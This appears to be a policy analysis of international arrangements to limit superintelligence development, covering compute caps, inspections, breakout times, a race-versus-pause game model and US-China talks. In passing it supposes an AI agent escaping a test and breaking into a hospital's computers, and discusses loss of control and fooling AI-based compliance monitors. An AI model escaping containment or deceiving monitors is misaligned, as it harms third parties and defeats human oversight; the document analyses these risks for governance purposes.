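OpenAI's recent results suggest that a rate based on past progress may be too low. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published these losses for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On the scale they used, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

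This does not mean that algorithms are becoming more efficient seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and the curve alone does not separate the two effects. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) suggested another explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If that is right, much of the acceleration came from catching up and may not continue.

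The measurements have other weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. OpenAI also acknowledged that its test set was small. Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was much more capable. Most of that progress came from later stages of training, which pretraining loss does not measure.

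OpenAI's data are therefore a reason for negotiators to prepare for the cap to erode faster, but they don't provide a new rate to put in a treaty. The safest response would be to review the cap often and test what models trained just below it can do, as the draft allows.

Another possibility is to limit loss itself, which Pachocki proposed as a basis for shared safety standards. Such a limit would not weaken as pretraining became more efficient. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A loss limit could usefully supplement a compute cap, which in the draft also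 covers later training, but could not replace it.

### Secrets that inspectors might take away

The checks that governments could start soonest tend to reveal the most information. An inspector who reads training code to look for forbidden methods can also learn permitted ones. A valuable algorithm may be simple enough to remember, so inspection could spread knowledge that weakens the cap.

Under the draft's safeguards, inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and the technical body would log access to training data. Military and intelligence sites could use more automated checks and admit fewer foreigners. That would protect legitimate secrets but also make those sites the obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

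Other provisions weaken these protections. The technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. It could also demand copies of models during and after training. Under a separate article, members would not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes priority. Otherwise, a French company's model, for example, might go to both governments without the company's consent.

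Like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Scher suggested using an AI system that would report only whether a site was following the rules, though a company might learn to fool it. Until such tools are reliable, inspectors could rely more on counting chips and limiting bandwidth, which reveal little about how a model works.

### From a complaint to an attack

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If the Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

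This procedure could work against most countries, but the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although Scher noted that no state had ever requested one. Under the AI agreement, the two countries would have to rely more on the inspectors already stationed in each other's declared data centres and on their own intelligence agencies.

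Any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. It would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but if the attacker were the United States or China, it could veto any criticism.

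The final penalty between the two great powers is therefore much the same as under MAIM. The treaty would give them better evidence, clearer limits and a chance to settle the matter before anyone used force. The promise not to retaliate is less convincing, because a government that had broken the agreement's main rule might break this promise too.

In the crisis exercises that MIRI described, even sabotage and missile strikes never halted AI development, which casts doubt on the threat of such attacks as a way to enforce a halt. The attacks would be more effective under a halt, because the chips would be in known places and the offender would have less advanced research to build on. Scher and colleagues cited the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and the 1998 air strikes on Iraq as precedents, but, as with MAIM, the targets were much weaker than their attackers. Sanctions did not stop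 North Korea from continuing its nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How quickly a state could break out

Breakout time is how long a state would need to build the forbidden system after deciding to break the rules. It is fairly short under the agreement because members keep their chips. If a government took the full five days to answer a complaint and another day to admit inspectors, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in those six days, fifty times the cap. It could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

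Resident inspectors would probably notice much sooner, especially if the government expelled them. The state would also need time to gather researchers and develop methods that the agreement had forbidden, and a training run at fifty times the cap might not produce superintelligence. But other members might have only weeks or months to act, so they would need to agree in advance on what counted as an emergency.

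Destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain could extend breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues rejected this option. The draft includes a milder measure that would let the Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Bandwidth limits could also help, since a state would have to reconnect its chips before starting a large run.

Whether such measures are enough depends on how well the research ban works. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, then after three years the same six days of computing would be equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP at the original efficiency. Other members would then have much less time to respond, even with the same chips and inspectors in place.

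## Whether governments would accept such terms

Every design except the bridge-power partnership depends on the leading AI powers accepting limits on their own programmes. Critics of a ban on superintelligence often doubt that any government would agree to one, because a state that stopped while its rival continued might end up under the rival's control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest if the state is sufficiently afraid of losing control of AI. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence.

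### When pausing is better than racing

In the model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and one of them always builds it eventually. A racing state that builds it first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. A pausing state still works towards superintelligence, but more slowly and with every precaution, and any system it builds is perfectly safe.

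A state receives 1 if it is the first to build a safe superintelligence. If its rival is first, it receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, when both states benefit equally, to 1, when the winner takes everything. If either state loses control of its system, both receive −C. C can be greater than 1, so a government can regard losing control as far worse than losing the race.

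Racing makes a state faster. Two equally capable states have even chances of winning if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−B). B is the risk that a racing state accepts, divided by σ, which measures how much luck affects the outcome. In Roussel and colleagues' first example, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. B is then 1.5, and the racing state wins about 82 per cent of the time.

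The table applies their formula to two equal states in that example. Each figure is the average payoff to one of them.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, and both states end up worse off than if both had paused. When C is 10, pausing is always better. When C is 5, each state does best by copying the other, so a moratorium and a race are both stable.

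If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). A state should therefore pause if C is at least 1.6. If the rival races, it should pause only if C is at least 8.9. More generally, let p be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and s the chance that a racing state keeps control of its system. The state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

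C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1.

Between these two thresholds, a state's decision depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. When C is 2, it should pause only if it puts that chance above 79 per cent, but when C is 5, 20 per cent is enough. Good inspections therefore matter most to governments that are only moderately afraid of losing control.

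These results are more hopeful than those of Tan's pre-emption model, where the first system was equally dangerous no matter who built it. Here a patient state removes the danger, so states have more reason to be patient when the potential catastrophe is larger.

### Leaders, laggards and the size of the prize

Roussel and colleagues also considered states with unequal capabilities. The table shows how large C must be for a state to pause in several versions of the example.

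| Situation | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, loser still receives 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, σ doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Always pauses | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker state less willing. Suppose C is 2 and one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader can accept pausing even while its rival races, because it still has about a 62 per cent chance of winning. The laggard will race even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Two equal states with the same fears could have agreed on a moratorium.

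Reducing the winner's prize makes both states more willing to pause. If the loser still receives 0.3, the lower threshold falls by about half. This supports proposals to share the benefits of AI, and agreeing to share might be easier than persuading a sceptical government that catastrophe is likely. But a promise to share would be subject to the commitment problem once one state had won.

σ measures uncertainty about which state will succeed, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, one of the states always succeeds. When luck matters more, a state gains less by cutting corners.

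### How much depends on beliefs

The payoff of 0.5 for mutual restraint is the average of winning safely and losing safely. A halt with no end date gives neither state a chance to win. If a government valued such a halt at 0.2, it would prefer the halt to racing alone only if C was at least 4. The model is therefore better evidence for a slow, careful approach to superintelligence than for a permanent ban.

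The assumed 15 per cent risk matters even more. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. A government might think the risk is much lower. If it put the risk at 5 per cent and expected the same speed advantage from racing, it would join a moratorium only if C was at least 6.8. At 1 per cent, C would have to be about 38.

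Roussel and colleagues argued that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cited a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures calling for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. They also cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. But these official steps date from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The polling is evidence that American voters might support a moratorium, but it doesn't show that their government wants one.

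The model also assumes that both governments assess the catastrophe the same way. If China put C at 5 and the United States put it at 1, China would want a mutual pause and the United States would race. China would then race too, because pausing alone would be worse. A moratorium therefore needs both governments to be worried enough.

Roussel and colleagues suspected that states would be more willing to pause if they were unsure which of them was ahead. If so, inspections that reveal how capable a rival's models are might make states less willing, by showing one that it could win or the other that it had to take risks to catch up. Counting chips and limiting the connections between them would reveal less about the models.

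They also noted that leaders face pressures at home. An American president might approve a risky project because the benefits would arrive before the next election, even if the country would be better off waiting.

### Whether China is racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned that a country that races might lose to its rival, provoke a war or help cause a loss of control that harms everyone. The game includes defeat and loss of control but leaves out war, so it probably makes racing look safer than it is. Rendall and colleagues feared, for example, that a race would encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leaving less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

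They doubted that China was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They saw less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct that clearly suggested it was trying to get there first. They attributed much of the talk of a race to the American technology industry, which has a commercial interest in avoiding regulation. They also noted that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do.

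This argument changes which threshold applies. If the two countries were equal, an American government that believes China is racing would pause only once C reached 8.9. If it believes China would hold back, 1.6 is enough. A mistaken belief that China is racing could therefore start a race. But a government might want to hide such a programme, so its public conduct is limited evidence. Chinese companies also have their own ambitions. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

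Rendall and colleagues also thought that leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they had concrete evidence of it. That disbelief would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also reduce leaders' interest in a halt. Evidence strong enough to change their minds might raise their estimates of both the prize and the danger. In the example, if a government raised its estimate of W from 0.5 to 1, the value of C at which it would join a moratorium would rise from 0.3 to 1.6.

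### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026, when Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Their officials had held a first discussion during trade talks earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

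The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is misleading. Trump says "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue covers AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government agreed to limit superintelligence in the stricter sense.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods might help the two countries agree on which systems are dangerous, bringing their estimates of the risk closer together. But it would not limit what either government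 builds, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The White House had said the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing had said it would be in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had expected that meeting to advance the dialogue, but neither he, in his account of it the next day, nor the Chinese state news agency mentioned a separate session. It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place or what it produced.

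The main result Bessent reported was an understanding about military AI. He said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in military decisions (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the same interview, he also described a narrower rule covering only major military operations. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but mentioned no agreement on military decisions. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

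If both armed forces follow it, the understanding could reduce the risk of automated escalation that worried Rendall and colleagues. It has little to do with the designs for controlling frontier AI because it concerns how armies use AI, not how anyone trains it, so a state could keep a person in charge of every missile and still race to build superintelligence.

The incident channel resembles the designs more closely. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. A prompt warning from Washington could help Beijing contain the damage and persuade it that the break-in was not an attack. Maas and Villalobos included such emergency measures in their 2023 list, and secure communication is an early stage in MIRI's path towards a halt. The channel could also make a standoff like MAIM less dangerous, though neither government has publicly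 said which AI projects it would consider threatening enough to sabotage.

The channel's usefulness depends on details that the two governments had not published by mid-November. Berkowitz wrote in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed how advanced its models were.

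Trump's views are a larger obstacle to an agreement on limits. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more measured, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the model, a leading state that feared losing control would be the first to pause. Trump's reluctance fits a government that sees little danger and much to gain.

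### Chip controls without an agreement

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to use chips abroad that they could not legally import.

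Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) said the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

The American rule restricts access to chips, as several of the designs do. Under MAGIC or the MIRI agreement, however, a state could gain access by accepting the same limits as everyone else. China cannot end the American restrictions by capping its training runs, and the United States does not have to cap its own.

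Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The controls may help them keep it, but in the model they could also make a moratorium harder to negotiate. If the controls turned two equal states into a leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning and a laggard with a 12 per cent chance, the laggard would join a moratorium only if C was at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 before. The leader would be more willing to pause, but this helps only if it wants a moratorium.

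The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in exchange for joint limits and inspections. It may not have this option for long, because access to American chips will become less attractive as China's own chips catch up. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

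Licensing could also prepare governments for stricter controls. To apply the rule, data-centre owners need to know who their customers are and how much computing power each one uses. A treaty capping training runs would need similar records, though inspectors from both countries would have to be able to check them.

### National bans and the case against them

Legislators in the United States and Britain, including Senator Bernie Sanders, have proposed laws to ban superintelligence. A national ban comes closest to the opening phase of *A Narrow Path*, and would create an authority that could later enforce a treaty.

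In the model, a state that bans superintelligence while its rival continues is pausing alone, which makes sense for equal states only if C is at least 8.9. A government would commit to much less by passing a law that took effect only when other leading powers adopted similar limits, but the law would do nothing until they did. The United States might be able to go first if its lead was large enough. A British ban could stop Google DeepMind's work in London, but its American parent company might move the project.

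Roussel and colleagues quoted the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Alibaba's plan as evidence that Chinese developers would continue. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, except perhaps for a government that thinks catastrophe is very likely. It is much weaker against a mutual halt with reliable inspections, because China would then have to stop too.

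A halt would still hold back innovation even if everyone stopped. Rendall and colleagues, who want to avoid a race, listed some of the benefits that advanced AI might bring, including faster economic growth and an end to much of the scarcity that causes conflict. AI might also help governments monitor arms control agreements and make promises they could not break, so a ban could delay some of the tools that would make a treaty easier to enforce.

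Other critics think a ban would be premature. Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues replied that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason to study the danger, but a law also has to specify what companies may not build. Draft treaties avoid having to define superintelligence by limiting compute instead.

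The objection that superintelligence is too distant to regulate has become harder to defend. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI research will be automated in 2027. Governments that wait for certainty might have little time left to negotiate.

Some opponents argue that a lead is safer than a ban. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States build a healthy lead, use part of it for extra safety work and then negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues objected that China might attack before the United States finished, and that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. They also doubted that Washington would use its lead for safety. Trump's comments in September support this doubt, because he treated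 American leadership as a reason to avoid guardrails.

Rendall and colleagues questioned whether governments could verify a moratorium and would accept the necessary monitoring. They also expected that better algorithms would eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. They thought joint safety research might succeed where more ambitious plans failed, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, for example, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

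Governments could accept such research much more easily than a halt, since neither would have to stop building AI. But if the research succeeded, it could also make them less willing to stop, because racing would be safer. If it cut a racing state's risk of losing control from 15 to 5 per cent without slowing it down, the value of C at which equal states would agree to a moratorium would rise from 1.6 to 6.8.

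## One secret training project under each design

Suppose a government secretly gathers 10,000 H100-equivalents to train a single model. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the chips would cost roughly $310 million, which many governments could afford. The chips would use about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling.

At 40 per cent of full speed, the cluster performs about 4 × 10^18 operations a second and takes 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, about three times the compute DeepSeek used to train V3.

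| Time since training began | Compute used | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| 42 minutes | 10^22 FLOP | The draft agreement requires approval and monitoring |
| 2.9 days | 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC and the draft agreement ban anything larger |
| 29 days | 10^25 FLOP | None, and the run ends |
| 8 years | 10^27 FLOP | The allied coalition requires approval |

Whether the government has done anything wrong therefore depends on the design. Its training run uses ten times the compute limit under MAGIC and the draft agreement, but only a hundredth of the limit in Forethought's coalition. MAIM sets no compute limit, so the answer there depends on what rivals think the model is for.

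### When the state is a member

Under MAGIC, cloud providers would block the run if the government rented its chips. If it owned them, other members would have to notice that chips were missing from the directory or find the site themselves. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggested that MAGIC might run a "compute bank" that would lend computing power remotely and monitor its use. A member with a legitimate need for 10,000 chips could apply there, so a secret cluster would look more suspicious.

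Finding the cluster would not stop the project, because the only penalty in the proposal is export controls and the government already has the chips it needs for the next 29 days. Hausenloy and colleagues left the enforcement rules for others to write, so there is no deadline for answering an accusation and nobody has a right to enter the building. An innocent member could also lose its chip imports on a false report and have no set procedure for clearing its name.

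In Forethought's coalition, a member could train this model openly. Exceeding the limit in 29 days would take a million H100s and about 700 megawatts, which nobody could hide. The high limit is therefore easy to police, but it allows any smaller run, even one that produces a model very good at AI research. Such runs would become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

If a founder attempted the larger run, the others could not use the kill switches against it, because the switches control only the project's own data centres. They would have to agree on a response by weighted vote, with no deadline, and the United States has enough votes to block any action against itself. A false accusation against a smaller founder would be less dangerous than under MAIM, because the founders would argue about it before anyone acted.

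MAIM has no members in its minimal form. The nearest equivalent to a member is a great power that has accepted inspections and a joint off-switch, but the switch would not work on secretly gathered chips unless manufacturers had built it into all chips. Without that, rivals would have to rely on spies and sabotage. A cyberattack that halved the cluster's speed would extend the run to 58 days. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps to disguise such attacks.

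Each rival would decide for itself whether to act. A rival might need hours if its hackers were already inside the network, or months if they were not. If the report was false, the rival would damage a harmless data centre, and the victim might never learn why.

The draft agreement gives members the earliest warning, because gathering the chips in an undeclared facility is already a violation, and Scher and colleagues thought intelligence services could probably find a cluster of this size. After a complaint, the accused government would have five days to explain itself and, if the Executive Council ordered an inspection, another day to admit the inspectors. During that day, foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

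That makes six days plus the time the Council takes to decide, for which the draft sets no deadline. The accused government and its accuser must also both approve the inspectors, which could add further delay unless they had agreed on a list beforehand. In six days the cluster performs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. For inspectors to get inside before the run crosses the cap, another member would have to complain at least three days before training starts. If it complained on day 10 and the Council agreed at once, inspectors would arrive on day 16, with 45 per cent of the run left.

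Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that members would wait for a ruling before attacking. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, allows ten days for an explanation. Waiting seems sensible because six days is only a fifth of the training run, and an inspection could prevent an attack on the wrong building.

If inspectors found no chips, the accused would have lost some privacy and one of its 20 possible inspections that year to a false report. A report can also be partly true. The draft counts every supercomputer as a cluster that needs monitoring, so a weather centre with 10,000 undeclared chips would break the rules even if it had never trained a model. Other members would have to decide whether its managers had neglected their paperwork or were hiding something. If a member bombed the centre before that was decided, the Council could call for sanctions against the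 attacker, but no article provides compensation for the victim.

### When the state is an outsider

A state that never joined would not be breaking a commitment. Under MAGIC, its main obstacle would be export controls, which it would already have overcome by gathering 10,000 chips. Members could tighten the controls, but to stop the current run they would need some form of coercion that the proposal does not include.

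The allied coalition would again have no objection to a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the outsider trained a model with a hundred times more compute, the founders could vote that the state was no longer in good standing. The state would then lose its share of the profits and its AI-related trade with members. That could hurt a small country badly, but it would hurt China much less because China has its own chips and models. The penalty is also the easiest to reverse after a mistake. The founders could restore trade and pay the withheld profits, although by then the excluded state might have decided to depend on them less.

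*Superintelligence Strategy* would use controls on chip smuggling, as well as sabotage, against a small hostile state. Governments would license chip sales, and software in the chips could check their location and shut them down if they crossed a forbidden border. The location check is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to identify the country. Scher and colleagues pointed out that owners of chips whose location is unknown could refuse to install the software updates.

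Under the draft agreement, the Council could ask a non-member country for information and propose an inspection, but the country would have no duty to accept. The draft encourages but does not require members to help search for projects in non-member countries. If members found one, they could move from sanctions to sabotage and finally to military force.

An outsider would therefore lack the six-day procedure that protects members from a mistaken attack. This gives it another reason to join, but it also means members might use force where their evidence is weakest. The outsider would not have promised not to retaliate either. If the accusation was false, it could regard the attack as an ordinary act of war.

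### Designs against cooperation problems

The table covers the six cooperation problems from the political science of institutions and Fearon's commitment problem. Each mark assumes that governments have adopted the design and it works roughly as planned. The marks for MAIM refer to its minimal form.

| Problem | MAGIC | Allied coalition | MAIM | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Addressed: cheats lose access to chips and shared results | Addressed: states that break the limit lose AI trade | Addressed: rivals disable the project themselves | Addressed: inspectors look for violations, and members can punish them |
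| Distribution | Left alone: no formula divides the gains | Addressed: fixed shares divide profits and votes | Left alone: states bargain over the gains later | Left alone: the halt postpones the question |
| Number of actors | Addressed: every state may join | Made worse: the small group leaves out China | Left alone: most states cannot threaten sabotage | Addressed: two governments decide, and others must join to buy chips freely |
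| Uncertainty about behaviour | Addressed: cloud providers and a chip directory reveal many large runs | Addressed: only projects too large to hide can break the limit | Made worse: fear of sabotage gives states a reason to hide | Addressed: inspectors watch chips, training and researchers |
| Uncertainty about the world | Addressed: the laboratory studies whether people can control powerful AI | Addressed: a large lead leaves time to examine worrying results | Left alone: sabotage reveals little about whether AI is controllable | Addressed: researchers gain time to study the danger |
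| Uncertainty about preferences | Addressed: members show restraint by giving up their own frontier projects | Made worse: outsiders see a US-led plan to build superintelligence | Made worse: preparations for defence and domination look alike | Addressed: a state that plans to race will find inspections costly |
| Commitment | Made worse: whoever seizes the laboratory gains everyone's research | Made worse: the coalition may break its promises once it is far ahead | Addressed: a threatened state can stop a power shift without a full war | Addressed: neither side builds the system that would shift power |

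The draft agreement does best largely because it requires the most of governments. A government that rejects its terms gets none of the benefits in the last column. The agreement also gives two governments vetoes that they could use to extract concessions from everyone else, a problem the table does not show.

The coalition's results come mostly from its small membership. Nine friendly governments can agree on shares and votes, but China, which they exclude, has more reason to fear them. Inviting China would ease that fear but reopen the argument over shares.

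### How the designs depend on one another

MAGIC cannot slow down safely without a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues said their plan could coexist with other institutions, such as a scientific observatory or an auditing body. In the secret-project scenario, the auditing body looks more necessary than optional, because somebody has to find the project's computing cluster.

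The draft agreement starts with a moratorium but also borrows from the other designs. Scher and colleagues wrote that explicit deterrence was central to making it work. Moving chips into known facilities would help inspectors count them and is also meant to make them easier to destroy. A government has less reason to break the rules if it expects that its rivals could disable its chips. If the halt ended in a globally monitored project, that project would need the rules on votes and profits that MAGIC lacks.

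For deterrence to be stable, rivals would have to negotiate inspections and joint off-switches. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects to treaties without a threat of force behind them, but the draft agreement includes such a threat. The jointly supervised recursion that might end the standoff would again resemble MAGIC.

Even the allied coalition might depend on threats. Forethought's list of ways to bring the United States into the project included threats by some countries of cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war if it tried to build AGI alone. It is hard to imagine the Netherlands or New Zealand doing this, and Forethought acknowledged that many of its suggestions looked unlikely under current conditions. A threat to withhold chipmaking equipment is much more believable.

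### A deliberate hybrid

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines shared control of compute with the threat of sabotage. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier chips at a few secure sites and develop AI there. It could punish a state by restricting its access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

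Member states would keep the power to stop both the organisation and one another. A minority of perhaps 30 per cent could trigger remote off-switches. As a last resort, militarily capable members could attack the data centres, which would be far from cities to limit civilian deaths. The strategy would also divide computing power by quotas based on population and need.

The organisation would take its early structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled those industries after the Second World War. The Community's executive could make decisions quickly, but national ministers could restrain it and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. Its institutions were working by August 1952, a little over two years after the French government proposed them. This is good evidence that former enemies can build a shared institution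 quickly, but weaker evidence that they would trust one with AI, because controlling Europe's coal and steel could not have given anyone permanent power over the world.

The hybrid has clear advantages against a secret project. The organisation could cut the offender off from AI services that its economy depended on, a much heavier penalty than stopping chip imports, and no great power could veto the response. But the off-switches would work on the hidden cluster only if its chips contained them, and smuggled or older chips might not. Members would then have to choose between attacking and waiting for the penalties to work.

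The combination also fills some of the gaps in its parts. Members could switch off the laboratory, which MAGIC alone has no reliable way to restrain. Quotas would at least partly settle who gets what, a question MAIM postpones. Putting most chips in a few places would make legitimate projects easier to watch.

Other weaknesses remain, and some get worse. If the organisation had 40 members, a 30 per cent threshold would let 12 of them shut down a dangerous project even if the other 28 wanted to protect it. The same 12 could also shut down a safe project, or threaten to do so until they received a larger quota. Requiring 21 votes would make such blackmail harder, but would let 20 members shield an offender by withholding their votes.

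Giving more states the means to attack also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If each capable state independently had a 2 per cent chance per year of attacking on a false alarm, the yearly chance of at least one such attack would be about 4 per cent with two states and 18 per cent with ten. The organisation's central sites would also remain valuable to any government able to seize them.

The hardest part of the strategy would be getting the United States and China to hand over control of most of their frontier chips and accept that others could disable them. To encourage this, France and Britain would warn other governments, including allies, about the conditions under which they might intervene. If the pressure failed, states would face more threats of sabotage and still have no shared control of compute.

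Combining designs therefore helps when one part makes up for a weakness in another, but adds a new way to fail when one part depends on another. If a hybrid needs three agreements, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding, its own chance is only one in eight. Measures that are useful alone avoid this problem. For instance, a chip registry and a channel for discussing suspicious sites would help governments respond to the secret cluster under all four designs, even if they never agreed on anything more ambitious.

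### Which designs are new

MAGIC is a stronger version of two models on the September 2023 list, joint research and enforcement. That list already covered research monopolies. MAGIC added a suggested compute limit and a research plan for the laboratory, but it left out the rules for decisions and inspections that a government would need before joining.

The allied coalition is also a form of joint research with exclusive rights. Forethought presented Intelsat as an under-discussed alternative to CERN and the Manhattan Project, and it is a useful comparison because it shows how unequal partners can own something together. The shares, voting thresholds and divided keys add detail that was missing, but they don't amount to a new kind of institution. The bridge-power partnership is even closer to the 2023 lists, since it resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative.

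Minimal MAIM has the best claim to be a different kind of arrangement, because it relies on coercion between states and needs no institution. However, states had threatened one another's weapons programmes long before anyone applied the idea to AI, so its absence from two surveys of institutions does not make it original. The stable form of MAIM is much less distinctive. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang grouped their own recommendations with the IAEA and the body that polices the chemical weapons ban, and put the Baruch Plan in a stricter category that they rejected. Inspections like the IAEA's were already part of the enforcement model.

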